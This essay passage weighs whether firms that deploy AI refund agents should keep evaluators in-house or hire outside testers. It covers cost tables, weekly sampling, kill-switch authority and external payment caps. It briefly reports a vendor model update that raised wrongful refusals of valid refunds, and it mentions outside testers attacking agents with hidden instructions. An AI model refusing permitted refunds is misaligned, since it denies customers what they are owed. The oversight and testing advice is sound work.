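A firm that wants its own evaluator may struggle to find a good one. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If thousands of retailers tried to hire people with METR's skills, most would fail, and the rest might draw them away from the laboratories, whose work fewer people can do. But testing refunds takes more common skills. A careful analyst and two experienced clerks could run most of the tests described so far, and the retailer could buy the security tests.

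A better objection is that in-house evaluation duplicates effort. If a hundred retailers use the same agent and each spends $40,000 a year looking for faults, together they spend $4 million and mostly find the same ones. A shared test centre could find the common faults for a small fraction of that. A small firm may also fail to get the logs or test environment it needs, because a vendor with thousands of customers has little to lose by refusing one.

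Scale matters most. The retailer's mix of cases gave it 3,060 more failures a month than the vendor's overall rate suggested. Assume that each failure costs $25 on average. (A wrongful refusal or an overpayment costs more, but some failures are only needless hand-overs to a clerk.) A shop with a hundredth of the volume and the same mix would compare with the retailer like this:

| | Retailer | Small shop |
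|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 40,000 | 400 |
| Unexpected failures a month | 3,060 | About 31 |
| Cost at $25 each | $76,500 | $765 |
| One evaluator at $120,000 a year | $10,000 a month | $10,000 a month |

The retailer would recover an evaluator's salary if the evaluator prevented 13% of its loss, but at the small shop the salary would be 13 times the entire loss.

This comparison overstates the value of evaluation, because discovering a failure doesn't remove its cost. If the retailer sends all 8,000 disputes to clerks, it avoids 3,200 failures that would have cost $80,000. But clerks cost $3.70 more per request than the agent, or $29,600, and if they get 8% of the disputes wrong, those errors cost another $16,000. The retailer gains $34,400 a month, less than half of the apparent loss.

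A purchasing manager could also have predicted the 3,060 failures from the vendor's own figures, without running a single test. An evaluator is needed for failures that appear only when the agent runs at the retailer. In the earlier example, missing delivery dates and similar problems could add 2,000 failures a month, which at $25 each would cost $50,000. The salary is worth paying if

volume × extra failure rate × cost per failure × share avoided > cost of the evaluator.

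If the extra failure rate is 5%, each failure costs $25, and an evaluator prevents half of the failures, a firm needs 16,000 requests a month to justify a $10,000 monthly salary. If each failure costs $100, it needs only 4,000. At $25 per failure, it also needs only 4,000 per agent if one evaluator covers four similar agents. These inputs are guesses until the firm has run some tests, so a firm near the threshold would do well to hire an outside tester for a month first and see how many local failures turn up.

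### What is hard to buy

Private data is a weaker reason to keep evaluation in-house than it may seem. For most retailers, protecting it makes outside testing slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The retailer already shares customer records with its vendor, and it can sign a similar agreement with a tester. Some firms, such as hospitals and banks, have records that are harder to share, and every extra copy creates another chance of a leak.

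Outside evaluators can also learn a firm's policies, since the clerks can explain most of the unwritten rules to them. But keeping up with changes is difficult. If the head of customer service tells her clerks to be generous with refunds for late Christmas parcels, an outsider who comes back in March will mark those refunds as mistakes.

Firms that use agents built by others may give outside evaluators more access than OpenAI did in its pilot. Even organisations with public support from many leading researchers got a limited number of weeks, approved contacts and no Slack access in that pilot. OpenAI is the subject of those assessments and has secrets to protect from competitors. A retailer that hires a tester to examine another company's agent wants the tester to find faults and has much less reason to hide anything. The retailer's project team might still restrict access to protect its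 launch, and someone senior would have to overrule it.

Daily presence is harder to replace. When the vendor's new model raised wrongful refusals in the earlier example, the clerks found the problem in their weekly samples after two weeks and about 900 extra refusals. An outside tester who visits every three months would take six weeks on average to find it, after nearly 3,000 extra refusals. An outside company could examine the weekly samples remotely, but the retailer's clerks would still have to judge many of the cases. If the retailer instead paid an outsider to work in its office every day for years, that person would effectively be an employee, probably at a higher price.

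Authority is the hardest thing to outsource. The retailer can contractually allow an outside tester to switch the agent off in an emergency, but someone who answers for the firm has to decide how much a wrongful refusal matters, which errors are intolerable, and whether to launch after a failed test. American bank regulators similarly let outsiders validate a model but expect the bank to oversee them. A contractor can advise on these decisions, but the retailer still faces the customers' claim and bears the financial loss.

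The sixth premise is therefore true in a modest form. Every firm with an agent needs someone inside who can understand a test result and act on it. At many firms, an existing manager who didn't sponsor the purchase will be able to do this in a few hours a month, and it won't require a professional evaluator.

### Dividing the work

A firm can decide how much evaluation to do in-house by considering four factors: stakes (how much harm one error does), volume (how many cases the agent handles), autonomy (how much it does without a person's approval), and reversibility (how easily the firm can undo a mistake). High stakes or high volume make it worth paying for more tests. When autonomy is high and reversibility is low, more of the tests must come before launch, because no one will be there to stop an error that the firm can't easily undo.

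| Agent | Testing before launch | Checks in use | Own evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies that a clerk edits | A few dozen cases by the team | The clerk's corrections, counted monthly | No |
| Pays small refunds alone at a small shop | The owner's own cases, plus any shared test | The owner reads cases and caps payments | No |
| Pays refunds alone at the 40,000-request retailer | Full acceptance test; outsiders test security | Weekly samples and alerts | Yes |
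| Ranks job applicants at a large employer | Tests for unfair treatment, checked by outside specialists | Recruiters' decisions, including rejected applicants | Yes, possibly shared with other agents |
| Could cause serious harm that nobody can undo | Outside specialists and the firm's own tests, whatever the volume | A qualified person approves each action | At least a named expert |

The firm should classify an agent by its most dangerous feature. An agent that deletes old customer accounts only twice a month could still, with one mistake, destroy records that the firm needs in court. The cheapest solution may be to change the system, for example by making every deletion reversible for 90 days. The agent then moves up the table and needs much less testing. A firm that can afford neither the tests nor a qualified person to approve the actions should not use the agent for that work.

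Even a firm with its own evaluators should buy some evaluation work from outside. Outside specialists are better at using hidden instructions to attack an agent, because they see new methods at many clients. An outsider can also judge a sample of the in-house evaluator's cases once a year, and a shared centre can test what all the vendor's customers share. The firm's own staff can then concentrate on its policies, connections and unusual customers.

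### What a small firm can do

The shop with 400 requests a month can start by choosing an agent that similar shops already use and asking the vendor where the agent fails and how often it succeeds on each kind of case. The owner can then write 30 test cases from last year's refunds, including a few that caused arguments, and run them in the vendor's demo. An agent that gets 15 of them wrong is not worth a longer trial.

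For the first month, the owner can approve every refund before it goes out. At one minute each, this takes less than seven hours, or about $200 at the clerks' pay rate. By the end of the month, the owner will have checked about 400 cases, as many as the retailer used in its acceptance test. If the agent does well, the owner can let it pay refunds under $50 without approval and read a quarter of them afterwards, along with every refusal.

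Rare errors also cost a small shop less. After 400 cases without a double payment, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, but at 400 requests a month that means at most three double payments, which would cost $180 at $60 each. After the same test result, the large retailer could still make as many as 300 double payments a month.

Low volume doesn't protect against one very large loss, such as a fault that makes the agent refund every order in the shop's history in one night. The owner doesn't need an evaluator to prevent such a loss if the payment provider can enforce a limit, such as $500 a day, outside the agent's control. Before launch, the owner should set the limit to $1 and try to send a $2 refund to check that the provider blocks it.
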